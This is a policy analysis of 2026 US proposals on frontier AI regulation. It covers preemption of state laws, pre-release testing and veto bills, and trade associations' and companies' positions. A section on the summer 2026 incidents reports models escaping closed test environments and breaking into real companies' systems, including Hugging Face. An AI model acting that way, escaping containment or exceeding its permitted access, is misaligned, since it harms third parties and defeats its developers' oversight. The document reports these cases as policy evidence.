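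The July bill limited preemption to "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States kept their power over children's safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. According to Lori Trahan's office, these limits won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the June version. They also came close to the principle BSA published in January, that Congress should displace only state laws on the issue it was addressing. Because the bill listed the subjects it covered, it settled most arguments about what counts as the same issue.

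The bill still did not define "new", so California could argue that Senate Bill 53, which came first, imposed no new obligations, and a developer could argue that any state duty beyond the federal ones was new. The preemption would also start at once, while the federal duties would take a year or more to begin. If a court agreed with the developer, Illinois could not enforce its audit law in 2027, although the first federal compliance audit would not be due until 2028. Lori Trahan's office reported that AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, supported the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. That would add very little to developers' burden, since they already have to comply with the state laws.

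Trahan went much further on November 19, when, according to Broadband Breakfast, a new section-by-section summary changed the preemption clause to "floor preemption", which would let state laws more protective than the bill survive. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, so it isn't clear how anyone would decide which laws are more protective. Deadlines are easy to compare, but it is harder to say whether a state audit that examines fewer subjects with deeper access protects people more than the federal one.

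For the developer in the example, the July bill meant at least three outside reviews a year: one compliance audit and two IVO reports. If the federal law were only a floor, Illinois could add its own audit, and if five more states followed, the total would be at least nine. The associations have warned about this multiplication of audits, and the federal law would no longer prevent it. States might accept the federal reports, much as New York adjusted its law to match California's, but a floor would not require them to.

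A federal floor might still benefit developers. Common federal definitions could make state laws more alike, and state legislators who trusted the federal audits would have less reason to create their own. If the revised text keeps the July bill's limits on emergency action, developers would also gain protection from another surprise like the one in June. These benefits are uncertain and would go almost entirely to a few frontier developers.

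The associations' records suggest that most would want more than a federal floor. They had all asked for preemption because they objected to differing state rules, which a floor preserves. CCIA was still fighting state laws one at a time this year. It opposed Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it. Broadband Breakfast's open questions before a December 1 panel, where CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, was due to speak, included whether CCIA would accept a federal floor and what the industry would trade for preemption.

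None of the six appears to have responded publicly to the November revision. They may be waiting for the text, or for the next Congress, in which Democrats will hold the House majority. Waiting also has a disadvantage for them, because a Democratic House is unlikely to repeat June's offer of three years of broad preemption in return for audits of the largest developers.

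## Bills that would let the government stop a model's release

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model in an emergency, but developers normally wouldn't need permission to release one. Four other proposals come closer to requiring tests and letting the government keep a model off the market based on the results. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the oldest in September 2025, two years after publishing their licensing framework. The other three became public between September and December 2026, after models had broken into real companies' systems during testing.

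| Proposal | What triggers review | Who tests and who decides | Timing | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Training above 10^26 operations | The Energy Department tests, but has no express power to refuse a release over the results | No deadline for a review | Not mentioned |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | The most advanced capabilities, not yet defined | The government could block a release; senators disagree about who should test | Not public | Overridden |
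| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft, December 2026 | Use of a frontier model inside or outside the company | Government evaluators test and the commerce secretary can block | Emergency orders almost at once, most other rules after 18 months | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Release of an advanced model | Independent verification organizations test and the government must approve | Length of review not reported | Stronger laws survive |

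### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department is a sensible choice because it runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and is used to guarding secrets. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

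Every developer of such a model would have to take part. On request, it would also have to give the department whatever the program needed, which could include:

- the model's code and weights
- the data used to train it
- the software through which people use it
- details of its design and training

The bill covers far more material than the Commerce Department asked for in 2024, when CCIA worried about how officials would protect companies' test results. Someone who stole the weights from the Energy Department would have the model itself, yet the bill has no rules on how the department should store this material or who may see it.

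A developer that did not take part, or withheld material, could not release the model, sell it or give outsiders access to it. The ban would cover publishing the weights for anyone to download, but not the developer's own use of the model. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act makes that figure the maximum for most violations.

The bill's text contains no safety criteria, although Nextgov reported that a developer could not sell a model until it met them. The department would test the model, give the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. A developer that cooperated fully could then release the model even if it had done badly on every test.

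The bill might still delay releases. Suppose the department receives the weights of the imaginary model from the first section on day 10 and needs until day 100 to finish its tests. The developer could probably release the model on day 60 as planned, since the bill requires it only to "participate in the program". But the bill does not define participation, and an official could argue that a developer who releases a model before the tests end has stopped participating. If a court agreed, the 40 days between the release and the end of the tests would cost the developer at least $40 million. Many companies would wait for the tests to finish, and the bill sets no limit on how long that may take.

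Two other drafting problems would matter to the associations' members. Developers would have to take part in the program as soon as the bill became law, up to 90 days before the program existed. The bill also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model as a developer, so a software company that adapted a large open model for accountants could have to give the department the original training data, which it never had. BSA's principle that each company should be responsible only for what it can see would be a good guide to fixing this.

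The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing. It would also have to develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously. The bill is closer to a compulsory research program than to the licensing system the two senators proposed in 2023, although the research could lead to licensing.

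### The Senate negotiators' draft

The next proposal came from senators with more power to pass a bill. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report based on anonymous sources. The draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have.

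The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. That duty could matter after a disaster, when a court might consider whether the developer had taken sensible precautions. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz wrote that he was working on biological and nuclear threats, a narrower subject than the FRONTIER Act covers.

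In 2025 Cruz tried to stop states from enforcing AI rules but offered no federal rules to replace them. This draft would also override state AI laws, but would impose federal duties on developers in return. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the next week, though it is unclear whether this was the same bill. The negotiators had published no text by September 14, and their draft was not among the three serious frontier bills that the newsletter Transformer counted in December.

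### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the two with the revised FRONTIER Act and judged SAFE the strongest.

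SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators might discover the imaginary model's hacking skills before the company's engineers started using it, and well before the 60-day countdown to release began.

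CAISI could also require developers to set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. For example, a developer might have to promise that its next model would use no more than three times the compute of its last. CAISI could require a certain level of human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would make CAISI a regulator with some control over the pace of development, whereas the bills that four of the associations endorsed would keep its work voluntary.

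If Congress passed SAFE in March 2027, most of its measures would not apply until September 2028, and developers would probably have released several more generations of models by then. But the secretary's emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so it is the only one of the four proposals that clearly amounts to model licensing. IVOs, the private auditors in the House bills, would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That approach has been getting stricter without a statute. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

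SAFE and MONITOR would let stronger state laws stand. Maloy said SAFE "leaves room for Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy is the only Republican formally backing SAFE, MONITOR or the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan has said she is still talking to Obernolte about FRONTIER.

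### What the associations' general principles suggest

It is unclear whether any of the six associations has responded publicly to any of the four proposals. In early December, SAFE and MONITOR were only days old, and the Senate negotiators had not published any text. The associations' general principles give some indication of their views, but they are not positions on these bills.

The most relevant recent statement is the Chamber's testimony to the New York City Council, published in October 2026, on a package of local AI bills. Tomkowitz (2026), writing for the Chamber, argued that standards should be "clear, objective, publicly available" before enforcement begins. He objected that several of the bills would require companies to comply with rules the city had not yet written.

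One of the bills would have required a third party to validate an AI system before anyone could market, sell or deploy it. Tomkowitz warned that this could "function as a pre-deployment approval system" and keep useful products off the market. He recommended limiting the requirement to clearly defined high-risk applications and replacing mandatory approval with risk assessments and documentation. The Chamber also opposed letting individuals sue. But it supported protections for employees who report safety concerns in good faith, and it supported efforts to make AI incidents more transparent, provided that companies had time to check the facts.

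The Chamber complained in part that the city's bill treated ordinary software like a frontier model. A federal law limited to a handful of developers would avoid that problem. But the Chamber wanted to replace approval with documentation even for high-risk applications, so it would probably oppose MONITOR. Its position on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is harder to guess. That bill would gather test data before anyone wrote standards for releasing models, which is roughly the order the Chamber asked for, but from the start it would fine companies that refused to take part.

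The other associations' principles suggest a similar position. BSA wanted CAISI's testing to stay voluntary. CCIA and ITI praised the June executive order, CCIA because it was voluntary. NetChoice objected to audits much less intrusive than placing evaluators inside a company. TechNet wants a federal framework for evaluating national security risks but hasn't said whether it should be mandatory. All six associations want federal rules to displace state ones. Of the four proposals, only the Senate negotiators' draft would do that, so an association willing to accept a government veto in exchange for preemption would have the most reason to negotiate over that draft.

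### Delay and the testers' capacity

Critics of a veto worry most about delay. David Sacks reportedly raised this objection to the White House's draft order in May, when the vetting was still voluntary. The delay would depend heavily on how many testers the government had. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an OpenAI policy blueprint, says that a federal gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", and that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

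As a rough estimate, suppose five frontier labs each finish six models a year and each review takes one team 30 days. A team could review 12 models a year, so three teams could handle all 30. If each team had 20 people and cost $6 million a year, the total would be $18 million, nearly twice CAISI's budget but very little compared with the cost of training the models.

Even with three teams, if all five labs finished a model in the same week, two would wait a month for evaluation to begin. SAFE might place a permanent team in each lab, which would cost $30 million a year and remove that queue. The evaluators could also prepare their tests while a model was still in training. SAFE is the most intrusive of the proposals, but with enough staff it could delay releases less than a small central office would.

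MONITOR would rely instead on private organizations, which can hire faster and pay more than a government agency but have to be licensed and supervised. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessments might be faster and more independent than assessments by a private industry built from scratch.

Congress could also limit the delay by giving the agency 30 days to decide, with one extension allowed for stated reasons. If the model could be released whenever the agency missed its deadline, a staff shortage could let a dangerous model through, but if the model had to stay off the market, the developer would be held up by the government's failure to hire. A reasonable compromise would be to allow release by default but keep an emergency power to stop the model, as long as officials had full access from the beginning.

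### Tests without an agreed pass mark

The Chamber's demand for standards before enforcement applies most strongly to these bills, because the government would need a standard for deciding which models to block. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports private independent verification organizations (IVOs) but concedes that testers, though they can learn a great deal by attacking a model, "still can't say when we've tested enough" to call it safe. Much of the best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have to negotiate with developers for access. The op-ed expresses hope that IVOs would bring money and talent into the field.

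The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines risk vaguely. Its "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 600 words when a user asks for 500. The department would also have to estimate the likelihood of a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which no test of a model can measure. Under this bill the vagueness would mainly produce confusing reports, since a bad result does not block a release, but the same wording in a licensing law would let officials refuse almost any model.

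According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

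Those numbers are clear, but showing before release that the risk is imminent could be very difficult. Testers might find that a model breaks into practice networks in 70 of 100 attempts, but they could not show that a particular criminal would use it next month to do $1 billion of damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model's release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

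A better standard would depend on things testers can observe, namely what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Congress might, for example, let officials block a model that can break into well-defended networks on its own until its developer shows that ordinary users cannot easily get it to do so. Testers would still disagree about what counts as well defended, but a court could review a decision made under this standard more easily than one based on a prediction about criminals' plans.

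### Competition with China and free speech

The argument about foreign competition is older than these bills. In 2023, ITI's Rob Strayer told senators that developers could easily leave countries with strict rules. A version of the argument about China is that Chinese developers would win customers while American ones waited for approval. If Chinese models were six months behind, a 30-day hold would cut the American lead in products on sale by a sixth.

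Holding back a release need not slow American research, since the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let a developer keep using its model internally while the government tested it. The objection that a bill would slow research applies more to SAFE, because its evaluators would test models before internal use and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow. If China did not adopt similar limits, the American lead might shrink. Supporters could reply that a lead is worth less if developers cannot control what they have built, but they would still need a plan for Chinese models that Americans can download.

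The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers models for use in foreign as well as interstate commerce, so a Chinese company selling a sufficiently large model to Americans would seem to need to hand its weights to the Energy Department. It would be hard to fine a foreign company that only published the weights online, but much easier to find the American companies that modified the model.

When the White House denied overseeing AI models in June, it brought up free speech. NetChoice's Patrick Hedger feared that later presidents would abuse vague powers over AI companies. Models produce text, and American courts are particularly suspicious of laws that require government permission to publish.

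This objection is fairly weak against a veto based on hacking or weapons tests, because those tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a hospital's network, rather than the opinions it expresses. But an official who can delay a product worth billions of dollars can also hint that the developer should change how its chatbot discusses the president. Congress could reduce that danger by forbidding officials to consider the views a model expresses, requiring them to give written reasons, and letting courts review their decisions quickly. The Senate negotiators' draft would at least provide for court review.

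### The 2026 incidents as evidence

Supporters of stronger powers rely heavily on events in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a closed test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Framework Podcast (2026). Days later, two House members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

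Twenty organizations cited the summer's incidents in a September 16 letter to the Senate. They included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which two years earlier had joined ITI in asking for a federal institute to test models. The signatories now wanted the government to set safety standards and require independent audits, with models examined before companies used them internally or released them. They also asked senators to preserve stronger state laws, which the negotiators' draft would override. They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

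Schiff (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published three days before the letter. He supported the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office quoted her as saying that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments".

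The incidents are strong evidence that developers can lose control of their models, but weaker evidence for letting the government veto releases. The models did the damage during tests, so a ban on selling them would not have kept them out of anyone's systems. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer could run the same test in the same badly isolated environment without violating the ban on deployment. Compulsory testing could create more chances for a model to escape if the testers were careless.

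SAFE fits the incidents better. Evaluators working inside the company could check that a test environment was cut off from the internet before anyone ran a dangerous test. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face could presumably have sought compensation from OpenAI. Liability would give developers a reason to check their own test environments even when no official is watching.

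The incidents also weaken the argument that legislators should wait for evidence of danger before giving officials a veto over releases. Waiting was reasonable in 2023, when the danger that a model might act against its developer's wishes was mostly a prediction. By the end of 2026, models had broken into real companies' systems, which largely removed that reason to wait.

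## Where member companies wanted different things

IBM and Microsoft were both BSA members when they took opposite sides on AI licensing in 2023. OpenAI, which shared Microsoft's view, joined BSA in July 2024 (BSA, 2024), and the association has had to speak for all three since then. The other associations also represent members that want different things. Software companies want Congress to define the duties of the labs they depend on. Some developers publish their models' weights and others never do. The leading labs disagree about how much federal regulation to accept.

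### Which companies belong to which associations

BSA introduced the list of 44 companies in its July letter with the words "members include", so there may be a few more.

For the other five associations, much of the evidence comes from the companies. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* lists the groups that received its largest contributions in 2025, among them CCIA, ITI, NetChoice, TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce. NVIDIA reported belonging to ITI and TechNet that year. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24* includes the Chamber and ITI but is incomplete, because it omits BSA, which counts Microsoft as a member.

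The associations' own statements and outside sources identify some of their members. TechNet welcomed OpenAI and Anthropic in separate, undated announcements, and by mid-2026 its Executive Council included executives from Google and Amazon. ACT (2026), a trade group for small app developers, told the Supreme Court in June that CCIA's members included Google and Amazon. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists people from both companies on its board. Dataconomy identified Meta as a NetChoice member in 2026, and Axios identified Amazon as one in 2023. InfluenceMap's *Amazon in Climate Change* identifies Amazon as a member of the Chamber.

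The table gives the date of the latest evidence for each membership. A question mark means the available evidence is inconclusive.

| | BSA | CCIA | ITI | NetChoice | TechNet | US Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, July 2026 | ? | Yes, Sept. 2026 | ? | Yes, undated | ? |
| Anthropic | Not listed, July 2026 | ? | Left, Sept. 2026 | ? | Yes, undated | ? |
| Google | Not listed, July 2026 | Yes, June 2026 | Yes, Sept. 2026 | Yes, 2025 | Yes, mid-2026 | Yes, 2025 |
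| Microsoft | Yes, July 2026 | ? | Yes, fiscal 2024 | ? | ? | Yes, fiscal 2024 |
| Meta | Not listed, July 2026 | ? | ? | Yes, 2026 | ? | ? |
| Amazon | Not listed, July 2026 | Yes, June 2026 | ? | Yes, 2023 | Yes, mid-2026 | Yes, undated |
| Nvidia | Not listed, July 2026 | ? | Yes, Sept. 2026 | ? | Yes, 2025 | ? |
| IBM | Yes, July 2026 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

A company's memberships don't reliably indicate its opinions. NVIDIA states that joining an association, or even sitting on its board, does not mean it agrees with the association on any issue. In 2025, Google contributed to both ITI and American Compass, a conservative group. A year later, according to Axios, ITI was trying to remove three chip-export bills from the defense bill, while American Compass was supporting them.

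The largest companies also depend on an association far less than, for example, a maker of accounting software with no lobbyists of its own. Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $5.3 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. Microsoft spent about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. TechNet spent $440,000 and NetChoice $60,000, so each of the six companies outspent the two associations combined.

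### Software companies and the labs that supply them

BSA matters a good deal to companies like Adobe, which makes design and office software and pays BSA $875,000 a year, compared with $300,000 for ITI. The most useful part of BSA's program for such a company is probably the principle that each company should be responsible only for what it can see and control.

Suppose 30 software companies build products on the same OpenAI model, and a thorough test for weapons-related abilities costs $2 million. If Congress required every seller of an AI product to test the underlying model, the 30 companies would spend $60 million to test one model 30 times, and most would do it badly. Under BSA's principle, OpenAI would test the model once for $2 million, which would save the software companies money and probably give the public a better test.

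OpenAI has its own reasons to accept this principle, which also protects a lab from having to answer for everything its customers do, such as a hospital's misuse of a hiring tool. Microsoft trains models, sells other companies' models through its cloud business and builds models into its own products. It would have duties in every role, so it has less to gain or lose from how a law divides responsibility.

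In its *Comments for the Record on the Federal Trade Commission Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), NetChoice also asked the agency to distinguish between developers and deployers. NetChoice represents internet platforms, so the idea has support beyond enterprise software companies.

Members would be more likely to disagree over how much a developer should have to do. A software company might welcome outside audits of the labs because it could show customers a favorable report without paying for the audit directly. OpenAI would have to pay for the audit and open its records. BSA's principle assigns the duty to the developer but leaves its extent open, which may be why both kinds of member can support it. This is an inference from what the members sell, and BSA's July letter does not describe any disagreement among them.

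One group's interests are easier to see in the same letter's passage on cybersecurity. BSA told senators that large language models "are not, and never will be, a standalone cybersecurity solution" and that companies would still need layers of protection for networks, cloud services, devices and applications. BSA's members Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Okta and Rubrik sell that kind of protection. BSA may well be right that a model cannot replace it, but "never" is a bold forecast from a group that also represents OpenAI, and it reads as if a security company wanted it included.

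BSA also supports a duty for companies other than the labs. It would require makers of generative AI applications, including Adobe, to attach hidden information about a file's origin to the images, audio and video their products create. But the standard BSA cites as an example comes from a coalition that Adobe and Microsoft helped found, so the requirement would mostly make compulsory what those two companies had already chosen to build. BSA opposes visible labels, which it considers too easy to remove.

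### Companies that publish weights and companies that don't

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia organized an open letter defending open weights. The three leading American labs, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were not among the original signers. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and Axios later described Anthropic as the only major company that had not directly signed.

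The letter argued that open weights create competition among chipmakers, cloud companies and application makers as well as among model developers. It also argued that customers who can run and adapt a model themselves are less likely to become locked into one supplier.

Nvidia benefits from open models because it can sell chips to everyone who runs a downloaded one. Software companies gain bargaining power. A company that pays a closed lab $10 million a year, but could run a slightly weaker open model for $4 million, can ask the lab for a discount even if it never switches. OpenAI and Google are among the labs that would face such requests, since they make most of their AI money from closed models. But both have also published the weights of smaller models, so they had less reason than Anthropic to stay off the letter.

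Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, wrote that OpenAI and Google reconsidered after news coverage focused on their absence. That is plausible, but they may just have needed a few more days to get approval. Masnick strongly opposes restrictions on open models, and accused Anthropic, which had never published a model's weights, of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good while saying it opposed a ban.

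Anthropic also had a grievance against some of the Chinese developers. In June it wrote to the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had carried out "the largest known distillation attack" against it, according to a CNBC report that Masnick quotes. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab that believes competitors are copying its work has a commercial reason to want limits on them, which outsiders cannot easily separate from any concern about safety.

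The letter dealt with bans on open models, so signing it did not commit a company to any view on testing before release. But the two subjects are closely connected, because nobody can recall published weights. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would not affect copies that people had already downloaded, so officials would have good reason to test an open model more strictly before release than a closed one.

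A rule like that would be defensible on safety grounds, but it would also help closed developers at the expense of open ones. Associations that represent both kinds of developer, such as ITI and TechNet, would find it hard to endorse. ITI and TechNet have each had Nvidia as well as closed labs among their members.

ITI's June 2026 testimony on distillation reads like a compromise between such members, with a call for action for the labs and a request for caution for everyone else. Flynn told senators that it was "deeply concerning" that adversaries were distilling closed American models and in effect stealing the labs' work, and that Congress should act. But he also asked for proposals "scoped carefully to avoid unintended impacts on the U.S. AI stack", the chain of technologies from chips to applications. American companies use distillation too, often to make a cheaper version of a model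 they own. Flynn did not say that members had disagreed, and careful drafting would be sensible even if they had all wanted the same law.

### How far the leading developers would accept federal rules

The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules divided the leading developers in 2025. Google and Meta are on the Senate Commerce Committee's June *List of Supporting Organizations*, which was apparently compiled for the moratorium. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a New York Times op-ed that the moratorium was too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

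OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were not on the committee's list, but they did not necessarily oppose the moratorium. CCIA was also absent, though it had published an article about how much money preemption would save. By August 2025, OpenAI was pressing the White House and Congress alongside Meta and Google to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

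The committee's list also names ITI, NetChoice, TechNet and the Chamber. The list is the best available sign that ITI supported the moratorium, but because the bill's sponsors control it, it is weaker evidence than a statement from ITI itself.

A different group of companies supported Senator Cruz's AI framework later that year, along with his SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies seek temporary waivers from federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes Meta and Microsoft but not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The same four associations are listed, and BSA and CCIA are again missing. Google was paying all four in 2025, so they were willing to endorse a proposal that one of their largest members had not publicly supported. Google may have agreed with them privately, or it may not have cared enough to sign.

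Anthropic's disagreement with the other labs extended to elections. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). The group's main opponent, a political committee called Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year on candidates who wanted lighter regulation. But Anthropic's support for regulation had limits, since critics thought the bill it circulated in Congress would make dangerous models harder to block.

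Companies' positions on audits changed quickly in September 2026. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altman said the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would match the commitment, while Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI division endorsed the essay without announcing similar commitments. It also reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and said three days later that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

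On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Although companies in the group had wanted different things from Congress a year earlier, they all promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings.

Accepting outside auditors under the accord was probably a bigger change for Google and Meta than for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already offered outsiders embedded access. Embedded access could let an evaluator watch a model develop, while an external auditor might visit once a year and read documents. Lau and colleagues do not name Microsoft, Amazon or IBM among the signers, so the accord is not evidence of those companies' views.

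Signing the accord also did not commit a company to supporting a law. The accord was voluntary, so a developer that dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the president but would not face the FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million a day. A company might sign because it believed in audits, or because it hoped a voluntary system would make a compulsory one seem unnecessary. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly.

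Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product take an antitrust risk that they would largely avoid if Congress ordered them all to do it. Four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A trade association cannot remove this risk by arranging the agreement, because antitrust law also applies to agreements made through associations. Developers that want to slow down together therefore have a reason to ask for binding rules.

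The accord also weakens one of NetChoice's arguments. In June, NetChoice warned that the audits in the Great American AI Act could put trade secrets at risk. Three months later, two of its largest members, Google and Meta, agreed to let in external auditors. They presumably think they can still protect their secrets. Their agreement makes it harder to argue that audits are too dangerous in themselves, although companies can choose their auditors and set the terms under a voluntary accord, unlike under a statute. The bill's provisions for sharing reports with states would also still need work.

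### What disagreement did to the associations' positions

The clearest documented case is Anthropic's departure from ITI, because ITI confirmed the cause, a dispute over three bills on chip exports. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress and allow time for a review before licensing sensitive chips for adversary countries. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. According to Axios, the review period in the AI OVERWATCH Act had shrunk from two years to 18 months, which ITI called "an eternity".

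ITI opposed the bills when it could have softened its letter or taken no position, and it lost one of the country's leading labs. An important member's objection evidently does not always stop an association, at least when other important members have a lot to lose. Nvidia, which sells the chips, also belongs to ITI, and its interests may have weighed more heavily than the lab's. ITI said only that its membership was "aligned".

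Six months earlier, several associations had defended Anthropic together. After the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, CCIA (2026) joined BSA and TechNet in a March 4 letter to the White House, warning of the consequences of giving that label to "any one American company". BSA signed although Anthropic does not appear on its July list of members. TechNet, CCIA and ITI later filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit over the label. Any member that sold to the government could imagine receiving the same treatment and could object to the precedent, whatever it thought of Anthropic's contract terms.

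The effects of these differences on positions about testing and audits mostly have to be inferred. The easiest effect to suspect is general wording. Flynn warned senators that "overly broad measures" aimed at one layer of the AI industry could have unintended consequences for the others. Chipmakers, cloud companies and labs could all endorse that warning, because each could use it to object to rules on the others. Flynn gave no example of a rule on models that would be narrow enough. But ITI, which represented 80 companies across all the layers, might have used the same words simply because the layers depend on one another.

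Silence, like BSA's on audits in its July letter, is even more ambiguous. The associations often support a proposal's aims while objecting to its details, but they can do this without any internal disagreement. When CCIA and the Chamber commented on the Biden administration's reporting rule in 2024, they asked for fewer reports and better protection of secrets, which no member would have had a reason to oppose. NetChoice's response to the June 2026 draft bill can also be explained without a split, since praising preemption while criticizing audits would have suited most large platforms at the time.

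A rough check on the inference is whether an association speaks more plainly where its members' interests coincide. BSA mostly does. It has asked in detail for impact assessments of high-risk uses, which most of its members would accept to gain customers' trust, but in June it promised only that it would later give its views on audits of frontier developers. NetChoice fits less well. Its members include both Google, which sells closed models, and Meta, yet it has been blunt about Biden's order, Trump's order and the audits. It may feel freer to speak because it lists limited government among its principles and can object to regulation on that basis without consulting its members on every clause.

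Six associations are too few to answer the question. A congressional committee could learn more by asking an association's witness which members disagreed with the testimony and then inviting those companies to explain why.
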